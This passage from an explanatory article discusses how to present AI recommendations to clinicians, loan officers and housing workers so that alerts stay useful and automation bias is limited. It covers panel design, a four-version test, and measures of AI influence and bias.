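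These preferences are a good reason to reduce false alarms, but they don't show that a quiet warning would work. All 15 clinicians had less than ten years of hospital experience and were discussing a hypothetical tool. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that some hospitals with such tools used pop-ups and others used coloured icons, but none reported which led to better care. At Vanderbilt, where the warning was about suicide, clinicians agreed to act on the pop-up about ten times as often as on the icon.

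To limit alert fatigue, the hospital should page a clinician only when a patient's predicted risk is high, and put other patients on a list that the clinician reviews during rounds.

It can also separate the request for attention from the recommendation. The system might page her to examine the man now because his blood pressure is falling, and show the AI's diagnosis and suggested antibiotic in a panel in his record. She would reach his bedside quickly and could still make her own diagnosis before reading the AI's.

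### A panel with a deadline

Many recommendations are less urgent than this but too important to leave unread for days. The software could keep each one in a panel and send an interruptive alert only if nobody has opened it by a set time.

In the study by Blecker and colleagues, a second-year resident asked whether the recommendation about a heart drug could pop up if nobody had reviewed the checklist by the end of the day. Blecker and colleagues then proposed combining the checklist with a pop-up as one possible approach. No published trial appears to have tested this combination, so whether it keeps the advantages of both designs is unknown.

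The deadline should leave enough time to act. For the heart drug, late afternoon might work, because the patient's own team is still there and can prescribe it before he goes home. For the plumber's loan, the deadline should fall before the credit union sends the money.

The alert also needs a narrow trigger. If a housing worker opens the strip in 6 of the 40 files she handles in a day, an alert for every unopened strip would interrupt her 34 times. The office could limit alerts to files where her award differs from the AI's by more than 100. If a tenth of the unopened files meet that condition, she would get three or four alerts a day. Sending them together at the end of the day would interrupt her less than sending each one as she saves the file.

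Staff may learn to open the panel just to stop the alert, so the software should record how long the panel stays open. Repeated alerts are another risk. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* suggests waiting longer before a postponed alert returns, or showing it at most two or three times per visit.

### Choices when building the panel

The decision field should start empty so that the recommendation doesn't take effect by default. The closed panel should look the same on every file, including files where the AI has no recommendation, and should have no colour, badge or number that reveals the recommendation.

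The team then has to decide when the panel unlocks. If it is available from the start, the worker can open it before she reads anything. A fixed delay is easy to add, but she can spend it doing something else. It may be better to unlock the panel once she has typed an amount and let her choose whether to open it. She then has her own number before she sees the AI's, and she can skip the recommendation on files she finds easy. She could still type a careless number to unlock the panel, so the team should look for first answers that take only a few seconds.

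The software should save that first amount even if she later changes it. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, the person's first choice was already selected when the question reappeared after the advice, so keeping it took less effort than changing it. A team that wants her to weigh both answers equally could clear the field before asking her again.

None of this will help much if disagreeing with the AI gets her into trouble. If she has to explain only the awards that differ from its recommendation, agreeing will always be less work. The office could ask for a short reason on every file, or on a random sample that includes cases where she agreed. It should also not criticise people for changing their first answer, or they will stop changing it even when the AI is right.

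Staff need to know why the panel is closed. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their instructions on 360 people before the experiment, and told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. They warn that people may take unexplained silence as a failure. Staff who don't know why a panel is closed might similarly assume that the AI is unreliable.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output. The article refers to interface tools but prescribes no layout, so a closed panel neither guarantees compliance nor rules it out. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or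 eligibility for public benefits, so the loan and housing software could both be covered. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A test that separates position from timing

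A team can compare four versions of the same screen to find out which part of the design matters. All four should have an empty decision field and show the same recommendation in the same text size.

| Version | Where is the recommendation? | When can the worker see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always-shown advice | Beside the decision field | From the start |
| Open side panel | At the side | From the start |
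| Closed side panel | At the side | Whenever she opens it |
| Human-first order | At the side | Automatically, after she answers |

Always-shown advice and the open panel differ only in position, so comparing them would finally test Yocco's claim about physical separation. Comparing the open and closed panels shows the effect of hiding the recommendation. Human-first order differs from the closed panel both in requiring a first answer and in then showing everyone the advice. A team with enough staff could add a fifth version, in which the panel unlocks after the first answer but stays closed until the user opens it.

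The team should randomly assign each person to one version and keep them on it, since habits from one screen can carry over to another. Old files are best for a first test, because the team knows the right answers and no tenant can lose money. When comparing accuracy, the team should count everyone who had the closed panel, whether or not they opened it.

The main difficulty is getting enough files on which the AI is wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50 to 60 percent on those files, the team needs about 390 judgements of such files for each version, and more if the same people make many of them. If the AI is wrong on one file in ten, the team needs about 3,900 judgements in total per version. Choosing files so that the AI is wrong on one in five would halve the work, but workers who see that many mistakes may become more suspicious of the AI than they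 would be in their real jobs.

For each version, the team should measure:

- **Consultation rate:** how often people open the panel, whether they do so before or after typing an answer, and whether the rate falls over several months. For an open panel, this would require eye tracking.
- **Accuracy:** reported separately for files where the AI was right and files where it was wrong, so that the team can apply the break-even rule.
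- **Time:** the total for each file, including any phone calls or second looks.
- **Evidence threshold:** for yes-or-no questions, whether people start saying yes on weaker evidence.

### Why agreement rates mislead

A team can't tell how much the AI influenced decisions just by measuring how often they match its recommendations. Someone can agree with the AI because it changed her mind or because she had already reached the same answer.

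In Campagner and colleagues' studies, two groups of doctors agreed with the AI at nearly the same rate but used it very differently. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 71 percent of the time for knee scans and 72 percent for spinal X-rays. But the influence index, which measures how much agreement with the AI rises between the first and final diagnosis after adjusting for chance, was about zero for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The exact gap is uncertain, because the paper's subgroup results for the knee scans are all slightly above zero, and only seven doctors took part in the X-ray study.

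The loan office could calculate the same measures when officers decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose an officer approves or declines 200 applications, and the AI is right on 160 of them.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 15 |

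Her agreement with the AI rises from 72.5 percent to 83.5 percent. If she and the AI each approve half of the applications, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. The adjusted score is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives 0.45 for her first answers and 0.67 for her final ones. The influence index is the difference, 0.22. But her accuracy rises only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent, because the AI led her to correct 12 mistakes and make 10 new ones.

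Two further measures show where she goes wrong. Campagner and colleagues' measure of automation bias compares how often she gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (a) with how often she keeps her right answer (b). Their measure of self-anchoring bias compares how often she keeps a wrong answer against correct advice (c) with how often she accepts the correction (d). With N decisions in total, the formulas are:

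$$\text{Automation bias} = \frac{a/(N-a)}{b/(N-b)} \qquad \text{Self-anchoring bias} = \frac{c/(N-c)}{d/(N-d)}$$

Her scores are 0.65 and 1.55. A score above 1 means the mistake is more common than the right response, so her bigger problem is rejecting good advice. A panel she can leave closed would probably make this worse.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a measure called appropriate influence, which tests whether people rely on the AI correctly more often than chance would predict. It is harder to interpret because, when a doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case raises the score only if the doctor becomes more confident, which a doctor who was already certain cannot do.

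All of these measures need a recorded first answer, so the team can't calculate them for the other three versions. It can compare influence across all four by varying the recommendation. On old housing files, it could show 600 to a randomly chosen half of the workers and 800 to the other half. If their average awards differ by 100, the recommendation moved them by half of the 200-point difference. If the shift is the same with the open panel as with the recommendation beside the field, moving the recommendation to the panel did not reduce its influence.
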